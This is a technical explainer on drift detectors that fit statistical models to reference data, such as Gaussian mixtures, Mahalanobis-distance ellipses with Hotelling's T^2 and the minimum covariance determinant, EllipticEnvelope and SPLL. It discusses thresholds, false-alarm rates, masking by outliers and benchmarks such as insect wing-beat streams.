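# Drift detectors that model reference data: Gaussian mixtures, elliptical boundaries and Isolation Forest scores

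## How a model of reference data becomes a drift detector

Drift, or concept drift, is a change over time in the probability distribution that produces incoming data. Programs that filter e-mail, grade loan applications or monitor machines for faults usually rely on a model fitted to past data, and they work well only as long as new data resemble the old. A drift detector reads a data stream, meaning observations that arrive one after another, and raises an alarm when their distribution appears to have changed. One family of detectors first fits a statistical model to reference data, a sample assumed to represent normal conditions, and then measures how well newer data fit that model. The model may be a single bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, a mixture of several, or a forest of random trees.

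*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza et al., 2020) describes an insect trap whose optical sensor records the flicker of infrared light when an insect flies through it. Each crossing lasts a few tenths of a second, and software turns it into 33 numerical features that describe its frequencies. A classifier uses these features to tell species and sexes apart. Temperature changes how fast the insects beat their wings, so the same species produces different features on a cold night and a hot afternoon. The team recorded about a million crossings at 20 to 40°C and arranged them into streams whose drift they knew exactly. One stream holds 52,848 crossings by three mosquito species. It starts at 30°C, drops abruptly to 20°C after 14,352 crossings and jumps four more times. The data do not include the temperature. In a test with two of the species, a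 classifier trained on all temperatures together was right 66% of the time at 24°C, compared with 86% for one trained at that temperature alone.

Let $D_i$ be the distribution that produces the $i$-th observation. The stream has drift if $D_i \neq D_j$ for some pair of observations. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) refines this definition so that it describes the process and not just the sample drawn from it. The paper also gives an equivalent condition, which is that a stream is free of drift exactly when an observation is statistically independent of its arrival time. There is drift, then, if a wing-beat frequency gives any information about whether the crossing came before or after the temperature fell.

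### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

In the trap, the features are the input $X$ and the species is the label $Y$. Their joint distribution is $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a change in $P(X)$ alone, often called virtual drift, from a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ alone, often called real drift, and notes that the two often occur together in practice. *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data* (Kuncheva and Faithfull, 2014) gives an example of real drift in which the same articles keep arriving, but the reader's interests change, so different ones count as interesting.

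Detectors that model unlabelled reference data respond only to changes in $P(X)$. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any number a detector computes from the inputs is a function of the inputs, so if their distribution stays the same, the distribution of that number does too. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran an input-only detector on artificial streams, and it reported a shift in the inputs after 1,000 observations but missed every change in the labelling rule. Souza and colleagues describe a partial exception, in which two classes gradually trade places and the inputs look alike at the start and at the end. The inputs do change in between, so a method that follows the intermediate steps can trace the swap.

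An alarm from an input-only detector is evidence that the data have changed, but the classifier may not have got worse, so retraining may not help. In Oda's stream where only the inputs moved, retraining the classifier used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. In a stream where the labelling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862, but an input-only detector would never have prompted it.

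### Four steps

Detectors that model reference data share a simple scheme:

1. Fit a model to the reference data.
2. Score each new observation against the model, which turns its $d$ features into one number.
3. Summarise the scores of a window, a run of consecutive observations, for instance by their average or by the share above some limit.
4. Compare the summary with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it lies beyond.

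A detector that models reference data is a special case of the framework in Lu and colleagues' review, in which a detector collects data, models it, measures dissimilarity and applies a statistical test. Many other detectors keep a sample of old observations and compare it with a sample of new ones, but this kind keeps a fitted model instead of the old sample. It still needs a window of new observations because a single observation carries too little information about a distribution. The window's length is hard to choose, a problem that *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) examines in detail.

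Step 2 loses information because a score typically records how unusual an observation is, but not in which direction. If all the points in a stream moved to one side of the mean while keeping their distances from it, a distance score would not change. For reasons like this, Hinder and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not guaranteed to find every drift in the inputs, however much data arrive.

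### Distances, mixtures and random cuts

The simplest model consists of a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean $\mu$ is the list of the $d$ feature averages. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal. Every other cell holds the covariance of two features, which is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $x$ from the mean is

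$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

With one feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the square of the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. With several features, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80, because the features usually rise together and in the second point one is high while the other is low. Points at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions, which a detector can use as an elliptical boundary around normal data.

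One ellipse is a poor description of data that fall into several groups. A Gaussian mixture adds up $K$ Gaussian distributions, called components, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and weight:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

The weights $\pi_k$ sum to 1, and each is the share of the data that its component accounts for. The usual score is the negative logarithm of $p(x)$, which is high for improbable points. Another score is the distance to the nearest component.

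No formula gives the best parameters of a mixture directly, so programs use an iterative method called expectation-maximisation. It starts from a guess and computes the probability that each component produced each reference point. It then re-estimates each component's weight, mean and covariance matrix, counting each point in proportion to that probability. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving. The result depends on the starting guess, and the user must choose the number of components, $K$. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, starts from the output of a simple clustering algorithm and picks $K$ between 1 and 10 with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs the quality of the fit against the number of parameters.

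Isolation Forest, an anomaly detection method, repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features until each point is alone. A point far from the others needs few splits, so it gets an isolation score near 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method does not use means or densities to compute this score.

### Anomalous points and drifted windows

Suppose the reference data have one feature and two clusters, with 70% of the points around 0 and 30% around 10, and a standard deviation of 1 in each. A new point at 5 is five standard deviations from both centres, so it is an anomaly. One such point in a window of 100 is weak evidence of drift because it could be a stray reading, but ten would be hard to explain without a change in the source. This is novel-region drift, in which points arrive where the reference data had almost none.

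Now suppose a window has 30 points near 0 and 70 near 10. Each point is ordinary, and the average squared distance to the nearest centre is still about 1, but the proportions have reversed. This is re-weighting drift, in which the proportions of known kinds of data change but no new kind appears. The insect streams contain both types of drift. A jump in temperature can push wing-beat frequencies into a range that was rare before, and Souza and colleagues also varied the class proportions to imitate daily rhythms of activity and the presence of predators.

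Whether a score responds to re-weighting depends on its formula. The mixture density includes the weights, so the reversed window has a lower average log-likelihood than the reference data. But a window with 90 points near 0 and only 10 near 10 has a higher average log-likelihood than the reference data, because more of its points are in the bigger cluster. A detector that raises an alarm only when likelihood is low would miss this change.

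### Thresholds, false alarms and AUC

The threshold can be calculated from theory if the data are Gaussian and their mean and covariance matrix are known. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With six features, the squared distance of normal points averages 6 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and one point in a hundred exceeds 16.8, the 99% threshold. Averaging over a window of 100 independent points divides the standard deviation by ten, so a window average of 7 is almost three standard deviations too high, even though a single point at 7 is unremarkable. Kuncheva and Faithfull, whose detector relies on this distribution, concede that real data rarely meet its conditions and that this makes a threshold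 hard to set.

The false-alarm rate is the share of drift-free cases that a detector flags, and it depends heavily on whether the cases are points or windows. The 99% threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1% per point. If a detector raised an alarm whenever a window of 100 points contained at least one flagged point, its false-alarm rate would be 63% per window. Even a rate of 1% per window means about 14 false alarms a day if a new window is complete every minute.

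Rule-of-thumb alarm thresholds work badly because the noise in any window summary depends on the size of the window. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested several detectors on 30 daily batches drawn from unchanged data. One was the population stability index, which compares histograms and has a customary threshold of 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records, and on none with 300. The index is not a model-based detector of the kind described above, but window size affects the noise in those detectors' summaries too.

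Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen drifted window scores higher than a randomly chosen drift-free one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the drifted windows tend to get the *lower* scores. Asadi tested one score, the average negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian mixture, on records of network connections. The AUC was 1.00 when anomalous records made up 10% of each drifted window, but 0.00 when the drifted windows held only normal records, with the most common components over-represented. In the second case, nearly every drifted window looked more normal than the drift-free ones, as in the 90-to-10 window. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares two samples directly, had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.98 in the two cases.

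A good AUC does not provide a usable threshold, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If clean windows score between 6.0 and 6.4 and drifted ones between 6.8 and 7.2, the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 7.5 would miss every drift and one of 5.5 would raise an alarm at every window. Placing the threshold between the two ranges requires examples of drift, which users seldom have when monitoring begins. Hinder and colleagues therefore treat the AUC as an upper bound on performance in use. Setting the threshold on clean data alone can also fail. When Oda tried this with a re-implementation of WATCH, a detector that monitors the scores of a deployed model, two of five further clean streams set off alarms at every threshold tested.

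The upper bound is sometimes low. Hinder and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures, Isolation Forests and similar models to the first 100 observations of artificial streams and scored the rest. At a moderate strength of drift, most AUCs were below 0.7 and Isolation Forest did comparatively poorly. In their survey they advise against using such models for monitoring. The test was hard because 100 observations make a small reference sample, and in two of the three datasets the drift changed only how two features were related, not the distribution of each feature. The AUCs also seem to measure how well single observations were ranked, so averages over windows might have done better. Still, the results are a serious reason to doubt that these models can catch subtle changes inside the region that the reference data cover.

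### What the reference data must be like

The scheme assumes that the reference data are clean and representative. Suppose that 5% of a one-feature sample comes from a fault that adds ten standard deviations to the reading. The fitted variance rises from 1 to 5.75. A later reading six standard deviations above the true mean then gets a squared distance of about 5.3 instead of 36. This is below the 99% threshold of 6.6, so the detector misses it. Unrepresentative data can cause false alarms. If someone fitted the trap's model on one warm afternoon, the first cool night would set off an alarm, because the distribution really would have changed, though not in a way anyone wanted to detect.

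The shape of the model also matters. A single Gaussian fitted to the two clusters at 0 and 10 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 22. The point at 5, in the empty space between the clusters, gets a squared distance of 0.18, so it looks more normal than nearly all of the real data.

The reference sample must be large relative to the number of features. A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, or 561 for the 33 features of the insect data, and errors in estimating them inflate the distances of new points. For Gaussian data with 33 features and 1,000 reference points, new normal points have an average squared distance of about 34, close to the theoretical 33. With 100 reference points, the average is 51, not far below the 99% threshold of 54.8, even though nothing has drifted. A mixture has to estimate such a matrix for every component. Asadi set thresholds on mixture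 scores for a false-alarm rate of 1% per point and measured 0.96% on network data with three features, but 4.13% on handwritten digits with 64 features.

The formula for window averages also assumes that observations are independent over time. Sensor readings taken a second apart tend to be similar, and Gower-Winter and colleagues point to this dependence in several data streams. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, a window of 100 carries about as much information as five independent points. The standard deviation of the window average is then more than four times what the formula predicts, so a threshold set at three predicted standard deviations will raise frequent false alarms.

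## One Gaussian: Mahalanobis distances and the chi-square threshold

The simplest detector of this kind fits a mean and a covariance matrix to the reference data, which amounts to drawing a single ellipse around them. In manufacturing it is called Hotelling's $T^2$ control chart. The chart plots the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new set of measurements, and an operator investigates when a value rises above a control limit. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) calls it the most commonly used control chart for several measurements at once. The Python library scikit-learn has a version called EllipticEnvelope, which fits the ellipse robustly to outliers.

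The ellipse can reveal faults that no single feature shows. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) works through a case with two sensors whose readings normally have a correlation of 0.9. After a fault, one reading is always as far above its mean as the other is below. Each reading still has its old distribution, so separate charts with limits at three standard deviations raise an alarm about once in 370 observations, the same rate as a chart for one healthy sensor. The $T^2$ chart has a 99% threshold of 9.21 with two features, so it raises an alarm whenever the first reading is more than 0.68 standard deviations from its mean, which happens in about half of all observations.

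### Testing a point and testing a window's mean

Hotelling's chart can test single observations or the mean of a window. For a window of $m$ observations with mean $\bar{x}$, the statistic is

$$T^2 = m\,(\bar{x}-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\bar{x}-\mu).$$

With $m=1$ this is the squared Mahalanobis distance of one point. For independent Gaussian data with known $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, $T^2$ has the same chi-square distribution for any $m$. With ten features the 99% threshold is 23.2 for a point and for a window alike. (A fixed radius of three standard deviations would leave out more than half of all normal points in ten dimensions.)

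The two tests differ greatly in sensitivity. Suppose the mean of ten features moves by a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5. The test on single points then flags 1.2% of them, compared with 1% before the drift, while the test on the mean of 100 points flags 86% of windows. Averaging the 100 squared distances would not help much, because their expected average rises only from 10 to 10.25, about half of that average's standard deviation. Averaging the points before squaring works better because it cancels most of the noise and keeps the shift, whereas squaring first discards the shift's direction.

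The opposite happens when the data spread out around an unchanged mean. If every variance doubles, the average squared distance in a window rises from 10 to 20, an increase of more than 20 standard deviations, but the test on the window's mean flags only 31% of windows. A monitor that needs to catch both kinds of drift should therefore compute both statistics. The ordinary $T^2$ chart responds poorly to small shifts, so engineers also developed charts that accumulate evidence over successive observations. Hotelling's test is also a baseline for newer detectors such as SPLL, which replaces the single ellipse with several clusters.

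### The cost of estimating the ellipse

The chi-square threshold is too low for new points when the mean and covariance matrix are estimates from $n$ reference points. Guillot, Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection*, give the distribution that replaces the chi-square:

$$D^2 \sim \frac{d(n+1)(n-1)}{n(n-d)}\, F_{d,\,n-d}.$$

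Here $F_{d,\,n-d}$ is the F distribution with $d$ and $n-d$ degrees of freedom, which has a heavier upper tail than the chi-square because it accounts for the noise in the estimated covariance matrix. With ten features and 50 reference points, the multiplier is 12.5, and 8.1% of new normal points exceed the chi-square threshold of 23.2. The correct 99% threshold is 35.0. With 500 reference points, the false-alarm rate per point falls to 1.3% and the correct threshold falls to 24.0.

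An error in the reference mean matters much more for window means, because averaging 100 points removes most of the window's own noise. For windows of $m$ points and a reference sample of $n$, the general law has the same form, with $1+m/n$ in place of $(n+1)/n$, so longer windows need a larger reference sample. With ten features, 500 reference points and windows of 100, the chi-square threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 4.3% per window, averaged over possible reference samples, where the user expects 1%. Any one monitor uses the same fitted mean for every window, so an unlucky reference sample keeps producing false alarms.

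The reference points have the opposite bias. Their distances are slightly too small because each point helped determine the mean and covariance matrix. The statistics program JMP therefore computes separate control limits for Phase I charts, which are used to check the same data that produced the fit, and Phase II charts, which are used to check later data against a historical sample. Drift detection is a Phase II task. With ten features and 50 reference points, 99% of the reference points have a squared distance below about 20.1, but 14% of new normal points lie beyond that value. With 500 reference points, only 1.4% of new normal points lie beyond the corresponding 99% limit. A threshold estimated from data should come from normal points that were not used in the fit.

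### Masking

Outliers in the reference data can inflate the fitted variance so much that the detector misses both them and similar later faults, as in the earlier example of a 5% fault. This is called masking. In a related effect called swamping, outliers distort the ellipse so much that normal points seem distant.

The limit on how far an outlier can stand out is easy to derive. Suppose a fault froze all the sensors of a machine at the same readings $a$ for a share $e$ of the reference period. Put the mean of the normal readings at zero and call their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The fitted mean is then $ea$, and the fitted covariance matrix is $(1-e)\Sigma + e(1-e)\,aa^\top$. Let $s = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}a$ be the squared distance that the frozen readings would have under a clean fit. Under the contaminated fit it becomes

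$$D^2(a) = \frac{(1-e)\,s}{1+es} < \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If 10% of the readings are frozen, the bound on their score is 9. They score 8.2 if their true squared distance is 100, and 8.99 if it is 10,000. Neither score exceeds the 99% threshold with two or more features. More features make masking easier because the threshold rises while the bound stays the same. With ten features, a share of 4.2% is enough to hide the fault, however extreme its readings are.

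If the machine later freezes for good, every squared distance in a window is below 9, while normal readings average about 10.1 under the same contaminated fit with ten features. An alarm on high average distances would never go off, because the frozen readings are slightly closer to the fitted mean than normal readings are on average. The test on the window's mean does much better, with $T^2$ close to 900 for a window of 100 frozen readings, because they all deviate from the fitted mean in the same direction.

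Masking also occurs in ordinary datasets. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) examines 59 Italian wines of one type, each measured for 13 constituents. Distances from the ordinary mean and covariance matrix reveal no outliers, but distances from a robust fit reveal seven clear ones. For malic acid and proline, two of the constituents, the outliers also produce a correlation of −0.37, whereas the robust estimate is 0.10. For control charts, *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) warns that outliers in the reference data can inflate the control limits and considerably weaken monitoring.

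### The minimum covariance determinant

The standard remedy is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s. It selects the $h$ of $n$ reference points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipse, so the method finds the most compact group of $h$ points and fits the ellipse to them alone. Trying every group soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows. Hardin and Rocke (1999), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, count 184,756 half-samples for 20 points and about $10^{29}$ for 100.

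Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published a fast approximation, FastMCD, in 1999. As Hubert and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works like this:

1. Draw $d+1$ points at random, compute their mean and covariance matrix, and rank all $n$ points by their distance from this rough fit. Keep the $h$ nearest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of those $h$ points, rank all the points again and keep the new $h$ nearest. This is a concentration step, and it can never increase the determinant.
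3. Start from many random draws, with two concentration steps for each. Continue with the ten subsets that have the smallest determinants until they stop changing, and choose the best.
4. Multiply the covariance matrix of the chosen subset by a constant, because the innermost $h$ points of a Gaussian sample are less spread out than the whole.
5. Drop every point whose squared distance exceeds the 97.5% chi-square threshold, and compute the final mean and covariance matrix from the rest.

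Tiny initial draws are important because they are more likely to contain no outliers. If 20% of the points are outliers and there are ten features, a random draw of 11 points is free of outliers about once in 12 attempts, while a random draw of half a large sample almost always contains some. Even so, the concentration steps only improve on their starting point, and *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) notes that they can get stuck at a poor solution.

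A smaller $h$ makes the MCD more robust but less precise. An estimator's breakdown value is the smallest share of outliers that can make its result arbitrarily bad. With $h$ at about half of $n$, the MCD has a breakdown value of nearly 50%, the highest possible for methods that do not depend on the units or orientation of the data. With $h=0.75n$ it is about 25%. But the smaller subset leaves out more clean data. Hubert and colleagues report that with ten features, the variances from a half-sample MCD are only 20.5% as efficient as ordinary ones, so they are as noisy as ordinary estimates from about a fifth as many clean points. The last step of the algorithm raises this efficiency to 82%.

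Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, tested a case beyond the limit by simulating 2,000 observations of 200 features, with 30% of the observations in a tight, distant clump. With $h=0.75n$, the subset had to include at least 100 outliers, and the average error of the estimated mean was 76.9, compared with 0.264 when they chose $h$ from the data. Their rule for choosing $h$ tracks the distance of the nearest point outside the subset as $h$ grows. This distance rises while the subset takes in normal points and drops once outliers begin to enter, so the rule stops at the first peak.

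A breakdown value of 50% refers to whole observations, and errors in single features can quickly affect more than half of them. If each of the 33 features in the insect data were wrong in 3% of readings, independently of the others, 63% of observations would contain at least one error. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), which fits Gaussians to neural-network features, therefore adds a cellwise MCD that handles individual wrong entries.

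### Thresholds after a robust fit

Distances from an MCD fit do not follow the chi-square distribution closely, even when all the data are clean and Gaussian. Hardin and Rocke found a better approximation. The most distant points in a sample almost never belong to the chosen subset, so they are nearly independent of the fit, much as new points are independent of an ordinary fit. Their distances should then follow a scaled F distribution:

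$$\frac{c\,(\nu-d+1)}{d\,\nu}\,D^2 \sim F_{d,\,\nu-d+1},$$

where $D^2$ uses the covariance matrix of the subset before any rescaling, and $c$ corrects for its reduced spread. The number $\nu$ describes how precise the matrix is. Hardin and Rocke obtained it from a formula for large samples and from simulation for small ones.

They then simulated clean Gaussian data and counted how many points in each sample lay beyond a nominal 99% threshold. The table gives their results for ten features, alongside the rates for new points under an ordinary fit, calculated from the F formula above. If the threshold were accurate, every rate would be 1%.

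| Reference points | Ordinary fit, chi-square threshold | MCD, chi-square threshold | MCD, F threshold with simulated $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.1% | 21.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The robust fit makes the chi-square threshold considerably worse in small samples because it estimates the ellipse from fewer points. The F threshold errs slightly in the other direction, which reduces sensitivity somewhat. Green and Martin (2017) point out that Hardin and Rocke developed the F threshold for subsets of about half the data. Todorov (2007) notes in a mailing-list reply, *Distribution of robust distances*, that it holds for the raw MCD, whereas the common R functions under discussion returned the reweighted estimate from the final step.

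### EllipticEnvelope and its contamination setting

EllipticEnvelope fits an MCD but sets its threshold from the training distances instead of a chi-square or F distribution. It computes the distances of all the training points and places the threshold so that a fixed share of them lies outside (Fritsch, *_elliptic_envelope.py*). The user sets this share with `contamination`, which defaults to 0.1. Despite its name, this parameter does not affect the fitted ellipse. `support_fraction` determines $h$.

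With the default setting, EllipticEnvelope labels 10% of the reference data as outliers even if the data are perfectly clean. For a large Gaussian sample with ten features, the threshold is about 16.0, compared with 23.2 for the 99% chi-square threshold, and one in ten new normal points is flagged. A drift-free window of 100 points will therefore contain about ten flagged points, give or take three, so a drift detector that counts them should raise an alarm only well above that number. If 20% of the reference data really are distant outliers, the default threshold falls among them, and half of them are labelled normal.

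A percentile threshold does not depend on a Gaussian formula. But EllipticEnvelope computes it from the same points used for the fit, so in small samples new normal points exceed it more often than the setting implies. This caused the 14% problem described above, and computing the percentile on held-out normal data avoids it. For users who compare raw MCD distances with a chi-square threshold, the same threshold can give different alarm rates before and after an upgrade to scikit-learn 1.8, which reduced the bias of its MCD estimates on Gaussian data. A percentile threshold recomputed after the upgrade would flag the same points if the change only multiplied all distances by the same factor.

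### Data that do not form one ellipse

Everything so far has assumed that the normal data are Gaussian, or at least form a single elliptical cloud. Heavy tails make the chi-square threshold inaccurate even when the mean and covariance matrix are exactly right. For example, if ten features follow a multivariate t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian, the 99% chi-square threshold gives false alarms on 6.9% of points instead of the intended 1%. A larger reference sample will not reduce this rate.

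A robust fit makes this problem worse. Extreme values enlarge the ordinary covariance matrix, but the MCD treats them as contamination and describes only the core of the data. Guillot and colleagues rescale robust distances so that their median matches the chi-square median. If a fit had the right centre and shape and used this scale, 20% of normal points from the same t distribution would exceed the 99% threshold. The user has to decide whether the extreme values are errors or a normal part of the stream, because the algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

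Two clusters cause the same dilemma. A single Gaussian fitted to the earlier clusters at 0 and 10 has mean 3 and variance 22. Suppose all new data move to 3, with a standard deviation of 1. Hardly any reference points lie there, so the stream has changed completely. But the average squared distance falls from 1 to about 0.05, and the $T^2$ of the window's mean is just as small because the window is centred on the fitted mean, so both tests miss the drift. A half-sample MCD would detect it, because it fits only the larger cluster, but it would also give points in the smaller cluster squared distances around 100. If that cluster is a regular night-time mode, 30% of normal points are false alarms. *Outlier Detection in the Multiple Cluster Setting Using the Minimum Covariance Determinant* (2004) extends the MCD and its F threshold to data with several clusters.

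Li and Jin's test on image pixels shows how large the effect can be in real data. They treated 2,009 non-skin pixels as normal and 491 skin pixels as anomalies, and described each pixel by its three colour values. A threshold of 97.5% should flag about 2.5% of normal pixels if they are Gaussian. With $h$ at half the sample, the fit flagged 31.5% of them and missed no skin pixels. With $h=0.75n$, it flagged 14.2% and missed 20.4% of the skin pixels, even though these made up less than 20% of the sample and the breakdown value was about 25%. Li and Jin's own rule for choosing $h$ flagged 15.3% of normal pixels and missed 2.4% of skin pixels. The breakdown value guarantees only that the estimates do not become arbitrarily bad, so the fit can still include anomalies that lie closer to the centre than many normal points do. The false-alarm rate was several times its nominal value for every choice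 of $h$, so the likely cause is that background colours do not form an ellipse.

### Many features and long streams

Recommendations for the size of the reference sample vary widely. Hubert and colleagues advise more than five observations per feature for the MCD, which means more than 165 for the 33 insect features. Fritsch advises more observations than the square of the number of features, which means more than 1,089. A sample of 165 may be enough to compute an ellipse, but it is too small for a chi-square threshold. Even an ordinary fit to 165 clean Gaussian points gives new points an average squared distance of about 42 instead of 33.

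When there are nearly as many features as reference points, the sample varies little in some directions by chance, so the estimated variances there are close to zero. Inverting the covariance matrix turns these variances into huge weights, so small deviations in those directions dominate the distance. Most remedies add something to the matrix before inverting it. The regularised MCD that Hubert and colleagues describe mixes the covariance matrix of the subset with a fixed, well-conditioned matrix, and it works even with more features than observations. *Elliptical Regularized Hotelling Tests for High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection* (2026) studies tests with a ridge, a constant added to the diagonal. Such changes alter the distribution of the distances, so the old thresholds no longer apply. *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T^2 in High Dimensions* (2025) addresses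 this for data in which the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size. It proves that its modified test keeps the intended false-alarm rate in the limit, but only for light-tailed distributions.

The MCD is hard to compute on long streams because the best subset depends on all the data at once, so each new observation would in principle require a fresh search. Guillot and colleagues know of no online version. They instead track the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and an analogous median for the covariance matrix. Each observation, however extreme, moves these estimates by a limited amount. In their simulations, this worked about as well as processing all the data at once. But they scattered the outliers randomly through the stream, so the results do not show how the method handles lasting drift, which an estimator that keeps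 updating would gradually treat as normal.

They also tested the method on server records with 38 measurements a minute, such as processor load, memory use and network traffic. Many of these measurements are nearly redundant, which makes the determinant close to zero for many subsets and the MCD's choice among them unstable. On two of the three machines shown, the MCD missed markedly more anomalies than the new method did. However, the servers were difficult for any detector based on Mahalanobis distance, because the distances of normal and anomalous observations overlapped substantially on all three machines even when the mean and covariance matrix were computed from normal data alone.

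## SPLL: comparing two windows through clusters

Ludmila Kuncheva, a computer scientist at Bangor University, introduced the semi-parametric log-likelihood criterion (SPLL) in *Change detection in streaming multivariate data using likelihood detectors* (2013). SPLL is a compromise between a single ellipse and a full Gaussian mixture, with several cluster centres but one covariance matrix for all of them. For three clusters in the 33-feature insect data, sharing the matrix reduces the number of variances and covariances to estimate from 1,683 to 561.

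SPLL compares a window of old observations, $W_1$, with a window of new ones, $W_2$. Kuncheva, in *Change-detection*, a public collection of MATLAB code, describes these steps:

1. Divide $W_1$ into $K$ clusters with k-means, an algorithm that alternates between assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The default is $K=3$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of each cluster and average the matrices, weighting each by its number of points. Call the result $S$.
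3. For each point in $W_2$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every centre, using $S$, and keep the smallest.
4. Average these smallest distances over $W_2$.
5. Swap the windows and repeat, so that the clusters come from $W_2$ and the distances from $W_1$.
6. Take the larger of the two averages.

If $W_2$ has $M$ points and $\mu_k$ are the centres found in $W_1$, the average in step 4 is

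$$\mathrm{SPLL}(W_1,W_2)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{x\in W_2}\min_k\,(x-\mu_k)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

In the earlier example with clusters at 0 and 10, all new data moved to 3, and the single Gaussian did not detect the change. With two clusters, the average in step 4 rises from about 1 to 9.8.

The swap helps detect changes that make distances smaller. If the standard deviation within each cluster halves, the average squared distance of the new points, measured against the old clusters, falls to a quarter of its normal value. The average for the old points, measured against the new clusters, is four times the normal value, so taking the maximum reveals the change. The swap also helps when a whole cluster vanishes, because its old points are then far from every new centre. The published code takes the maximum, but Faithfull, Rodríguez and Kuncheva (2018), in *Combining Univariate Approaches for Ensemble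 Change Detection in Multivariate Data*, describe averaging the two directions, which would reduce the factor of four to about two.

The swap requires SPLL to keep the old observations as well as the fitted model. SPLL also fits clusters to every new window, so both windows must be large enough to estimate a covariance matrix.

The number of clusters, $K$, also affects how SPLL responds to a change. Suppose one feature has four equal groups at 0, 10, 20 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 1. With $K=3$, k-means has to merge two neighbouring groups. If it merges those at 0 and 10, their cluster is centred on 5 and the shared variance is 13.5. If a tenth of the next window then falls around 5, where there were no points before, the average distance drops slightly, from 1 to 0.91. With $K=4$, it would rise to 2.7.

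### From the likelihood to a distance

SPLL starts from a Gaussian mixture whose components have equal weights and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, and here the largest term belongs to the nearest centre. The negative log-likelihood of a point therefore has an upper bound:

$$-\log p(x)\;\le\;\tfrac12\min_k D_k^2(x)+\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|+\tfrac d2\log 2\pi+\log K,$$

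where $D_k^2(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from centre $k$. SPLL keeps only the first term on the right, doubles it and averages it over the window. The abstract of the 2013 paper concedes that this "trades some theoretical rigor for computation simplicity". Each simplification discards something different.

The shared covariance matrix discards differences in the spread and shape of the clusters. If two clusters have the same number of points and standard deviations of 1 and 3, their shared variance is 5. A reading four standard deviations from the centre of the tighter cluster gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3.2 instead of 16.

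SPLL weights all clusters equally, so it misses drift that changes only their proportions, as in the earlier example where the 70% cluster and the 30% cluster trade proportions. Swapping the two windows does not make this drift detectable.

Replacing the sum with its largest term introduces a smaller error. The bound is almost exact for a point close to only one centre, but it is too high by $\log K$ for a point equally close to all $K$ centres. With three clusters, this error is 1.1, or 2.2 on the scale of squared distances.

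The term $\log|\Sigma|$ is constant as long as the clusters stay the same, but swapping the windows changes them. In a true likelihood, this term penalizes a widely spread fit. SPLL omits it, so its two averages are not on a common likelihood scale.

### Tests against Hotelling's test and Kullback-Leibler distance

The 2013 paper compared SPLL with two other criteria on 30 real datasets with artificially induced changes. One was Hotelling's test for equal means. The other was the Kullback-Leibler distance, which compares the shares of points that fall into each cluster:

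$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{k}q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of cluster $k$ in the old window and $q_k$ its share in the new one. This criterion has the opposite blind spot to SPLL. When shares of 70% and 30% reverse, it rises from 0 to 0.34, but it does not respond if points move away from a centre without getting closer to another.

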